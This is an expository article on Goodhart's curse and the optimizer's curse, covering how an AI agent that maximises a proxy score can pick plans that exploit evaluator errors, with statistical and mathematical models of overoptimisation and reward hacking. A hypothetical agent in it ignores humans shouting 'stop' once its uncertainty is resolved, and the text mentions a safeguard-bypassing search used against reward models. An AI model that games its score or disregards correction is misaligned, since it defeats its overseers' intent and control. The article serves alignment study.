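# When a superintelligent agent's evaluation of its plans diverges from what the plans do

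## How an agent chooses plans by its own scores

A planning agent considers courses of action, predicts the results of each, scores those results and carries out the plan with the highest score. The agent can compute this score, but people usually want something from the plan that nobody has managed to put into a formula or that nobody can measure until the plan has run. When a plan's score doesn't match how well it would give people what they want, the agent still chooses by the score. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied parts of this problem as the optimizer's curse, Goodhart's law and overoptimisation. The problem matters most for a superintelligent agent, one that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, because it would search through more possible plans than any person could check.

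Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the standard example of a planner, a chess program that looks many moves ahead and outputs the move with the best expected result. The program plans within a single game, while people plan across domains. A person might make a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive the car to the supermarket for milk. A general planner would follow similar chains through the world at large.

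Systems of roughly this form are already in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes AI systems that propose research ideas, write the code, run the experiments and return whichever result scores best within the budget. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for discovering algorithms, edits programs, scores the new versions automatically and builds on those that score well. Akhbari treats the evaluator (whatever assigns the score) as a separate component because a rise on a leaderboard can come from better search or from a score that is easy to push up, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

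### Value, score and error

Let V be a plan's true value, meaning how good its actual effects are by the intended goal. Let U be the score the evaluator gives the plan, and let X = U − V be the error. When X is positive, the evaluator overrates the plan.

Arbital's *Context disaster* gives a deliberately crude example that fits these symbols. Some programmers want an AI to make people happy, and they train it to produce smiles. The invented numbers below put V and U on one scale, where zero is the value of the world in which nobody switches the agent on.

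| Plan | True value V | Score U | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the assigned work well | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Tickle people with robot arms | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| Give people heroin | −40 | 30 | +70 |
| Turn all reachable matter into molecule-sized smiling faces | −100 | 1,000 | +1,100 |

The agent picks the last row because it has the highest of the four scores, which is how its procedure is meant to work. Without that row, the agent would give people heroin, and without heroin as an option, it would tickle them. If good work is the only plan available, it does good work, and programmers who test it at that stage will see nothing wrong. In the fable, the AI gains these options roughly in the order of the table as it grows more capable. The score of its chosen plan rises from 5 to 1,000 while the true value falls from 6 to −100.

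### Errors of prediction and errors of valuation

An agent can misjudge a plan by predicting the wrong effects, or by predicting the right effects and valuing them wrongly. Every error in the table is of the second kind, including the heroin case, where the agent knows exactly what the drug does but values its effects wrongly.

Intelligence helps with prediction, and an agent can check its predictions against what happens. If it expected forty smiles from a joke and got two, it has evidence that its model of people is poor. It also has a motive to repair the model, because better predictions lead it to results that score higher. Results don't expose a wrong valuation in this way. If the agent wrongly gives molecular smiles a high score, expects to produce a great many and does so, nothing in the result surprises it. People may object, but their objections correct the valuation only if the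 scoring rule already treats objections as evidence about value.

The obvious remedy is to write the rule that way, so that the agent regards its score as an estimate of what people want and improves the estimate as it learns. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* takes up this proposal by introducing a third quantity, T, the target as the programmers formally defined it. They hope that T means V. The agent does not know T at the start and acts on an estimate, so the error splits in two:

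X = (U − T) + (T − V)

Learning shrinks U − T, which covers bad forecasts and ignorance about the target. It doesn't change T − V, which is set by the programmers' definition.

Suppose the agent's designers define human values by some procedure applied to human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it watches how people behave and heeds a warning that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in full detail, resolves its uncertainty, and finds that the best outcome under the definition it was given is feeding people heroin. It ignores shouts of "stop!" because they now give it no new information about T, so people lose the protection that its earlier ignorance gave them.

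This is hard to fix. If the programmers choose a target that the agent can never become certain about, human behaviour, including shouting, may stop counting as evidence about it. An agent cautious enough to avoid every doubtful plan may never act, and the programmers will be tempted to switch off its caution in cases that look safe.

This is a constructed case, and it shows only that intelligence *need not* reduce T − V, not how large T − V would be in a real system. With a good definition of T, every increase in intelligence would benefit the programmers.

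Developers seldom write the valuation by hand. They often train it from examples, as with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Training introduces its own errors, which Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish from the mistake of specifying the wrong goal. These errors arise because a model can represent only some functions, learns from finitely many examples, and stops training short of the optimum. They put most weight on the finite examples, because far more rules match the intended rule on any given sample than match it everywhere. A vision model may learn to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them and then miss an insect against a different background. More data and computing reduce training errors but do not eliminate them, and they do not correct a wrongly specified goal.

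### Measuring how hard an agent searches

An error in the evaluator does no harm if the agent never finds a plan that exploits it. The chance that the agent will find one depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent favours high-scoring plans when choosing.

The simplest measure is N, the number of candidates compared. In best-of-N selection, the agent draws N plans from a starting distribution (such as a language model's ordinary answers) and keeps the one with the highest score. Other procedures have no N. Reinforcement learning, for example, gradually adjusts the agent towards behaviour that scores well. For these procedures, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen plans has moved from the starting distribution. If p is a plan's starting probability and q is its probability after optimisation, the KL divergence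 is the average of log(q/p) over plans drawn from the new distribution, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a concrete way to interpret KL divergence in nats. If an agent keeps drawing plans until one lands in some favoured set, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there. Five nats therefore corresponds to accepting about one plan in 150.

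For best-of-N the usual conversion is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

A plan's rank u is the fraction of the starting distribution that scores below it. The rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1, and the density for the best of N draws, N·u^(N−1), is therefore also the ratio q/p. Over the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, so log(q/p) averages log N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, which is as selective as taking one plan in four. With N = 1,000, it gives 5.91 nats, or about one plan in 370. Reaching 10 nats takes some 60,000 candidates, as OpenAI notes, so sampling and sorting is an inefficient way to apply a lot of optimization pressure.

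Researchers long treated the conversion formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it gives only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs. However large N is, selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. This is often the case for long texts but often not for short answers.

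A nat of KL divergence also means different things under different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against reward models using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain. Some changes to a model's behaviour increase the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can raise the score while adding little divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is suitable for comparing runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods.

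### Why a superintelligence raises the pressure

A more intelligent agent considers more plans. As the set of options grows, the highest available U can only rise or stay the same, but the V of the plan with that U can fall. Akhbari calls the consequence for automated research an "overfitting tax", meaning that the more runs a search ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator overrates the winner. Spreading the search over many rounds does not avoid this, because the effect depends on the total number of candidates scored.

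A superintelligent agent also considers stranger plans. An evaluator trained on examples is most reliable on cases similar to those examples. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial marks of quality largely determine the score.

A superintelligent agent can also carry out its plans. A weak agent that thought of turning all reachable matter into smiling faces would correctly predict that it would fail, so the plan would score close to zero. The same plan scores 1,000 for an agent that could carry it out. N and KL divergence don't capture this change well, because both take a starting distribution of plans as given, and a gain in power changes which plans are feasible.

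The larger set of feasible plans also includes plans that are better as measured by V, such as ones that cure diseases. More intelligence raises both the highest value and the highest score the agent can achieve, but the problem is that the agent chooses plans by their score.

### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If regulators require banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, on a particular definition, accountants will rearrange the balance sheets to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a less reliable sign of whether a bank is sound.

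Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate. He used the name Goodhart's Curse for the result, which is that an agent that powerfully optimises U will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V. This requires no ill will or interest in V, because the agent is looking for plans with very high U, and an unusually large error is one way a plan can get a high U.

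"Goodhart's law" covers several processes. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later defined them formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

- Regressional: a high score is part real value and part lucky error, so selecting for the score selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
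- Extremal: plans with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary plans on which anyone observed the link between score and value. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: score and value go together, but raising the score by some other route does nothing for the value. Taking up basketball will not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, arranges for high scores to serve those goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

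*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional effect is hardly what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the regressional effect alone gives no reason to stop optimising. Garrabrant calls it the most benign of the four and advises anyone who faces only this effect to keep choosing the plan with the highest score, which is still the best bet even though it will fall short of its score. Arbital credits him with the standard illustration, in which U and V follow correlated bell curves and picking the largest U probably brings a very high V.

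The result of that illustration reverses if the bell curves stay correlated but only points inside some large circle around the average are possible. If an agent draws N points and picks the one with the highest U, a larger N at first raises both U and the true value, V. As N grows without limit, the choice approaches the point on the circle furthest in the direction of U, where V is only average. U keeps rising throughout, but the entire gain in V is eventually lost.

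Arbital says that nobody had yet stated convincingly when the curse applies, and offers the smiles example as a hint. An agent that maximised real human happiness (V) would produce more smiles (U) than there would otherwise have been, though only a minute fraction of those physically possible, so the best plan by V scores fairly well on U. An agent that maximised smiles would produce no happiness, so its plan would be worthless by V.

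Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, the plausible default is that true value falls as the score rises, possibly without bound, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Gao and colleagues call the stage after such a turning point overoptimisation. A growing error X is not enough to show that a system has reached this stage, because X also grows when harder search is still raising V, but more slowly than U. The evidence has to show whether V keeps rising, levels off or falls as optimisation pressure increases.

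## Statistical theory: choosing the best-looking of many plans

A simple statistical model with a random error X is enough to work out what happens to V as the agent searches harder. The answer depends mostly on how often very large errors occur and whether they affect good plans or bad ones.

### The optimizer's curse

The model comes from business decisions, where analysts estimate what several investments are worth and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) assumed that the analysts are unbiased, so their overestimates and underestimates of any given investment average out. They proved that the executive should still expect the chosen investment to be worth less than its estimate.

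The argument is short. Suppose the options have fixed true values V₁, …, Vₙ and each score is right on average, so E[Uᵢ] = Vᵢ. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the option that is really best, and therefore

E[max Uᵢ] ≥ max Vᵢ.

The chosen option cannot be worth more than max Vᵢ, so on average its score is at least as high as its value. The gap is positive whenever the errors are large enough to change which option scores highest.

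In Smith and Winkler's basic case, three options are each worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is worth 0. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2, a figure that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes from a standard AI textbook in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

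The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because errors then change the winner less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart. Their corrected figures (Smith and Winkler 2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54 at Δ = 1, where the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, and 0.07 at Δ = 3, where it does so 98% of the time. Their original figures were too low; the one for Δ = 1 was 0.22.

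In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) describes the problem as an over-optimistic estimate of what a decision will bring, and warns against taking "curse" to mean that the decision itself is bad. With three worthless options, the agent loses nothing by trusting the scores, since no other choice would have been better. Trusting the scores leads to worse choices in one of two worked examples, but not in the other.

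### An example in which harder search helps

Let V and X be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is then poor, with as much error in its scores as value. If a plan scores u, symmetry gives the best guess about its value. V and X have the same distribution and add up to u, so each accounts for half of it on average:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The score U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of N plans scores, on average, √2 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. On average, half of that score is the plan's actual value.

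| Plans compared, N | Winner's score U | Winner's true value V | V if the evaluator were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

An agent that compares a million plans overstates the value of its chosen plan by 3.4, compared with 1.1 for an agent that compares ten, but it also does three times as well. With this poor evaluator, an agent gets 71% of the value it would get with a perfect one, however many plans it compares. The agent should keep searching as long as search uses few resources, and should halve its forecasts.

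The correlation between U and V is weaker among the top plans. In this example it is 0.71 over all plans, about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, and about 0.19 among the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that for bell-curve errors this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, though extremely slowly. The score becomes a weak guide to which of two excellent plans is better, but excellent plans as a group remain far better than the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign.

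### An example in which more options make the choice worse

In the first example, every plan's score was equally noisy. Now suppose a raffle winner may take one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, which the winner can judge fairly well, with an error of standard deviation 1. All the others are widgets worth 1 each, which the winner judges badly, with an error of standard deviation 4. None of the judgements is biased.

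| Number of widgets | Average score of the best-looking widget | Chance of taking the book | Average true value of the prize taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 87% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 53% | 5.7 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 14% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 0.4% | 1.0 |

Once there are about fifty widgets, the best-looking widget scores higher on average than the book. With a thousand, the winner almost always takes a widget, expecting it to be worth 14. A very high score is good evidence that the prize is of the kind that is hard to judge, which in this raffle is also the worse kind.

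The effect can make an agent do worse than choosing at random. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates an agent that samples points from a landscape with quiet and noisy regions. As the agent took more samples, the average value of the point it chose fell, eventually below that of a random pick. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a similar result in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012). If reliability varies enough between options, the top-scoring option is predictably not the best one.

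Every widget in the raffle is worth exactly 1, so searching through more of them cannot turn up a better one. If their values varied with a standard deviation of 2, harder search would eventually improve the result again, because part of a high score would then come from real value. The prize taken would be worth about 3.9 with a thousand widgets and 5.3 with a million, but it would not get back to 10, the value of the book, until there were around 10²³ widgets. A theorem about the limit of infinite search may therefore describe a stage that no agent reaches.

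### Why the tails decide the limit

As the agent searches harder, the winning plan comes from further out in the distribution of scores. What that plan looks like depends on the most probable way to reach a very high total. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains this with plots of V against X, but a little arithmetic explains it equally well.

Suppose a plan scores 100, and the score is the sum of its real value V and an error X. We can measure how improbable a combination of V and X is by the negative logarithm of its probability density, ignoring constants. If V and X follow independent standard bell curves, this measure is V²/2 + X²/2. An even split of 50 and 50 gives 2,500, while a plan with no value and an error of 100 gives 5,000. The even split is far more likely, so a high score brings substantial real value. If the densities instead fall off as e^(−√x),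 which is much slower, the even split gives √50 + √50 = 14.1 and the lopsided plan gives √100 = 10. The lopsided plan is now more likely, so the winning plan is either almost all value or almost all error. If errors have the thicker tail, it is almost all error. The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two cases, because every split of the 100 gives the same total.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if F̄(x), the probability of exceeding x, falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx)·F̄(x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal distribution. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example.

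*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when V and X are independent and the agent picks a random plan from those scoring above a threshold t, in the limit as t goes to infinity.

- **Light-tailed error.** If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and F̄_X(t+1)/F̄_X(t) → 0, then E[V | U > t] → ∞. The condition requires each further unit of error to be harder to come by than the last, without limit. Bell-curve errors meet it.
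- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose X is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for it: P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) → 2. Suppose also that V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, so that tᵖ·F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V].

In the heavy-tailed case, the agent picks a plan that is no better, on average, than one drawn at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the agent loses only what it had gained by searching.

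The reason lies in how the chance of clearing the bar, F̄_X(t − v), depends on a plan's value v. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ and the bar is 1,000, a plan worth 3 clears it only 0.9% more often than a plan worth 0. If errors follow a standard normal distribution and the bar is 10, the plan worth 3 clears it more than a hundred billion times as often as the plan worth 0.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

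Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the original, where they hope the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues also proved that this precaution fails when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the first that is arbitrarily close to zero.

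The construction moves a probability of c/t to scores above t, which raises the average by at least about c. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and c = 10. Moving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to scores above 10,000 raises the average by 10 or more, with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. Moving 1 in 100,000 to scores above a million has the same effect on the average, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t fell exponentially, as e^(−t), either move would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

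When true value is light-tailed, a model that has barely moved from its starting distribution cannot have gained much true value. So there are models with an arbitrarily high score, a negligible penalty and no more true value than the original. This result does not assume that V and X are independent. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of V, loosening the penalty towards zero lets V grow without bound.

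Training won't necessarily find such models. Kwa and colleagues say that score and divergence will more likely grow together, which leaves room for V to rise. They worry more about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In those setups, the model can raise its score further only by making its rare exploits more extreme or by giving up quality elsewhere, and they think V would probably end near its starting level.

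### Measuring the tails of two reward models

The theorems make a vague worry measurable, and Kwa and colleagues measured it on two open reward models, a small one that OpenAssistant built on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments language models read). They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 shorter texts, which Starling scored.

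The small model's scores on random strings roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a bell curve's, and one outlier might indicate a heavy tail, but another standard test was consistent with a light one. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

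Sampling can miss very rare events, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings with a method designed to bypass language models' safeguards. The best string it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move Llama 13.35 nats from its ordinary behaviour, about as far as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. On this evidence, Starling does not allow the kind of exploit the heavy-tail theorem describes, in which a small divergence produces a large gain in score.

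The evidence has three important limits. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of U, and a light-tailed U only suggests a light-tailed X. X could still be heavy-tailed if huge errors always cancelled huge values, though this seems unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Finally, both reward models judge short texts, and value and error would have far more room to vary in large plans carried out in the world.

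### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

Several cases fall between unlimited gain and total loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sorted them by the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring plans. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

In the first example, the plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors in their scores follow an exponential distribution. The average true value rises with the score at first and then levels off. Past that point, raising the minimum score reduces every plan's chance of reaching it by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad plans above the minimum stays the same. More search then neither raises nor lowers the average true value of the plan the agent chooses.

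With a heavier-tailed, power-law error, V rises, peaks and then falls back to its starting average of one half. The negative correlation arises because the larger a power-law error already is, the further beyond that point we should expect it to lie. Suppose the bar is 10 and the error's density falls as x^(−3.5). Among plans that clear the bar, worthless ones score 16.7 on average and the best possible ones score 16. The worthless plans score higher because they need larger errors to clear the bar, and larger errors overshoot by more on average.

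A high correlation between score and value in ordinary conditions offers little protection against errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that selecting a fraction of plans smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may backfire, where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.9, selecting any fraction smaller than about the top half may backfire. Picking the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't carry over to bell curves, where a correlation of 0.71 was good enough for a search through a million plans.

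They also let both value and error follow power laws. If the error's tail is thinner than the value's, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to value among the highest-scoring plans. If it is sufficiently thicker, the correlation between score and value among those plans turns negative, but this can require very strong selection. In one of their cases, the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the value's, which makes the overall correlation higher than 0.9999. The harm began only when the agent picked roughly the best plan in four million, so testing the evaluator on a few thousand plans would have given no warning.

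Maier and colleagues base their pessimism about general-purpose AI on these results. An evaluator avoids the strong form only if its error has a thinner tail than the true value. They think this is unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the score doesn't constrain. Nobody can check, since measuring the tail of X would require the formal definition of V that developers lack. This point about measurement is stronger than the claim that a thinner tail is unlikely, because the value of very good plans might have a thick tail too. Not knowing the tails is a good reason not to rely on a benign outcome, but it doesn't give the probability of a bad one.

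### When the error depends on the value

Independence means that a plan's true value gives no information about how wrongly the evaluator will score it. Under that assumption, selection can't do worse on average than a random draw, because a better plan needs less error in its favor to reach any given score and so reaches it at least as often as a worse plan. All the harm described so far under independence is therefore a loss of earlier gains. Harder search can do worse than no search only if errors depend on value.

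Plans with larger effects on the world are very likely also harder to judge. Thomas and Kwa expect both to be true of complicated, heavily optimised plans, although some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A critical comment under their essay goes further, arguing that if an AI's proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the human judge's error is nothing like random noise, because the usual relationship between quality and rating no longer holds at all.

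Bell curves are forgiving even here. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that for a high bar m

E[V | U > m] ≈ m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the score, as in the earlier example. The covariance of U with V is a + c, so harder search helps exactly when score and value are positively correlated. They assume a > b, which guarantees a positive correlation.

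Outside that family, harmless-looking dependence between the error and V can cancel the benefit of light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a case where V follows a standard bell curve and the evaluator is unbiased at every level of V. It scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, and makes errors (with a standard deviation of 2) only on middling plans, worth between −1 and 1. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling plan with a large error than from a plan worth 10, so the winner is nearly always a middling plan. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of V at 0, but it is 1, because a middling plan near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way the gain is capped, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of V.

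El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed the worst case. Every plan is worth zero or less, and the evaluator's errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. The errors differ only in having slightly thicker tails for worse plans. Yet as the score required for selection rises, the expected value of the selected plan goes to minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the errors at every level of V would not reveal the problem.

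Dependence can even reverse the rule that lighter tails are safer. In an example of Majka and El-Mhamdi's, V is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors go to the plans with the least value. V then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score rises, and the lighter the tail of the error, the faster it falls. (They use "strong" for this outcome, where V goes to its minimum, and "weak" where V merely stays below some level short of its maximum, so the labels don't quite match El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.)

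In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 settings of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how hooked people get on what they have already seen. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction available was 56,539. They present the simulation as a suggestive toy example, which is fair because they chose the size of the measurement error themselves.

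Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues measured true reward falling as optimisation pressure rose, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with very large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They measured different reward models from those in Gao's study, however, and leave open the possibility that Gao's had heavy-tailed errors.

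### Correcting the scores with a prior

An agent that knows about the optimizer's curse can allow for it, and this is the main reply to everything above. Smith and Winkler recommend starting from a prior, a distribution that describes how good options of this sort usually are, and combining it with each score by Bayes' rule. The agent then ranks options by the resulting average, the posterior mean. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the score's error has standard deviation s, the corrected estimate is

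m + (U − m)·τ²/(τ² + s²).

The noisier the score, the further this pulls it back towards m.

If the prior and the error model are right, the correction removes the expected disappointment. The corrected estimate is by definition the average of V given all the scores, and the agent's choice depends only on those scores, so choosing introduces no further bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction also improves the agent's choices. For any set of scores, the option with the highest corrected estimate has at least as high an expected value as the option with the highest raw score.

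In the example with two standard bell curves, the correction halves every score and so doesn't change the ranking, but in the raffle it changes the choice. Suppose the winner believes that prizes are usually worth about 2, give or take 3, and knows the typical error for each kind of prize. A book that scores 10 gets a corrected estimate of 9.2. A widget would have to score 22 to match that, which would require an error of more than five standard deviations. With a thousand widgets to choose from, the winner now takes the book over 99% of the time, compared with 0.4% before, even though the prior was only roughly right.

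Mistakes in the error model do more harm. If the winner thinks that judgements of widgets are as reliable as judgements of books, the correction shrinks all scores by the same proportion and changes no choices. The best-looking of a thousand widgets gets an estimate of about 12.8 and is worth 1. Suppose the mistake is milder, and the winner puts the widgets' error at 2 when it is really 4. With fifty widgets the correction still works fairly well, and the winner takes the book about 86% of the time, up from 53%. With a thousand widgets that falls to about 21%. The same error model passes a test with few options and fails with many, because a larger search reaches further into the part of the distribution where the model is wrong.

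One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that correcting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. The objection fails if the model is correct, for the reason just given, but it holds if the model is incorrect, because the corrected estimates then have errors of their own and the agent selects for those errors.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional form of the problem. The usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that one of the hypotheses in it is true, but an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so its hypotheses will normally all be simplifications. The agent needs calibrated estimates, meaning that no one could improve them by systematically lowering the high ones. It can learn calibration from experience,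 but only for the kinds of scores it sees often, and searching hard over plans turns up scores it has rarely or never seen. The *AISC team report*, from the AI Safety Camp research programme, similarly says that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the region where designers have data on true value, so the agent depends on its prior to evaluate them.

Which plan an agent chooses can depend on the error distribution it assumes. If a plan's true value V is light-tailed and the error follows a power law, the correct posterior mean of V rises with the score up to a point, then falls back towards the prior mean. An agent with the right model would therefore choose a plan with a moderately high score over those with the highest scores. If it instead assumed bell-curve errors, it would shrink all the scores in proportion and choose the plan with the highest one.

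Demski also doubts that spreading belief over many candidate definitions of value is safe under heavy optimisation. An average of several slightly wrong definitions is another slightly wrong definition. If the true one has less than half the weight, the agent may sacrifice it completely to do well on the others. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed handling Goodhart's law through uncertainty of this kind, replied that this problem arises only if true value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If value falls steeply when something important runs out, an agent that knows this will protect it. Armstrong's solution depends on giving the agent more correct information about V, so it supports the view that Bayesian correction is only as good as the information it uses.

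### Symmetric uncertainty about the error

*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an agent that knows its score U is imperfect but is uncertain about the error X. Any pattern of errors is exactly as likely as its negative. Since V = U − X and the errors average to zero, the expected value of every plan equals its score. The agent's best choice is therefore still to maximise U, so knowing only that the score is imperfect does not change what it does.

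This is consistent with Smith and Winkler, whose evaluator is also unbiased, because the two setups condition on different things. In Smith and Winkler's, the errors average zero given the true value, E[X | V] = 0, so a high score is a sign of a positive error. In Armstrong's, they average zero given the score, E[X | U] = 0, so the score needs no correction. An agent can move from the first setup to the second by using Bayes' rule to correct its scores. It then maximises the corrected score, which will be the wrong quantity if its model of the errors was wrong.

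People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean more than that a score is imperfect. They mean that pushing it to the extreme does damage, and Armstrong finds that this knowledge breaks the symmetry. Consider a factory that wants nails (V) and counts straight pieces of metal (U). The mirror image of V is 2U − V, twice the pieces of metal minus the nails, and maximising U would serve that goal splendidly. Nobody wants it, so the agent can discount it. Formally, let π₀ be some default course of action and π* the one that maximises U. If π* is worse than π₀ by true value, then

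X(π*) − X(π₀) > U(π*) − U(π₀) ≥ 0.

An agent that accepts this maximises U minus its revised expectation of X, which is in general a different goal from U. A more powerful agent can push U higher, so it learns more from the inequality.

It is doubtful how much this helps. A reader of the essay objected that the inequality concerns one course of action, and that unless the agent knows something about the structure of X, it can find another that scores nearly as well and exploits a different error. Armstrong himself says the restriction isn't enough to arrive at a good V. In *The reverse Goodhart problem* he adds that some goals do better than expected under a proxy. For example, if someone cares about total welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst off, the total will grow faster than the proxy. Anyone who expects damage from optimising a proxy is therefore already assuming something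 about what people value and how the proxy differs from it.

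## Mathematical models: maximising a nearly correct measure of value

In the statistical models the errors were random, so part of the harm came from bad luck. Other researchers remove this randomness by supposing that the agent predicts the result of every plan perfectly and errs only in its values. The error X is then a fixed function of the outcome, and whether harder optimisation helps depends on which outcomes the agent misvalues and which it can reach.

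### Leaving something out of the score

Designers often score only what they can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this by describing the world as a list of features that people value. True value V and a cost function C both rise with every feature. The agent can reach only states with C ≤ 0, so it eventually has to give up some of one feature to get more of another. Each feature has a minimum level. The score U rises with every feature it includes but leaves out at least one, and the agent keeps changing the world until U is as high as possible.

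Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, which would free resources without affecting U, and use them to increase a feature that U includes. This would raise U, so the world would not yet have reached the state with the highest score.

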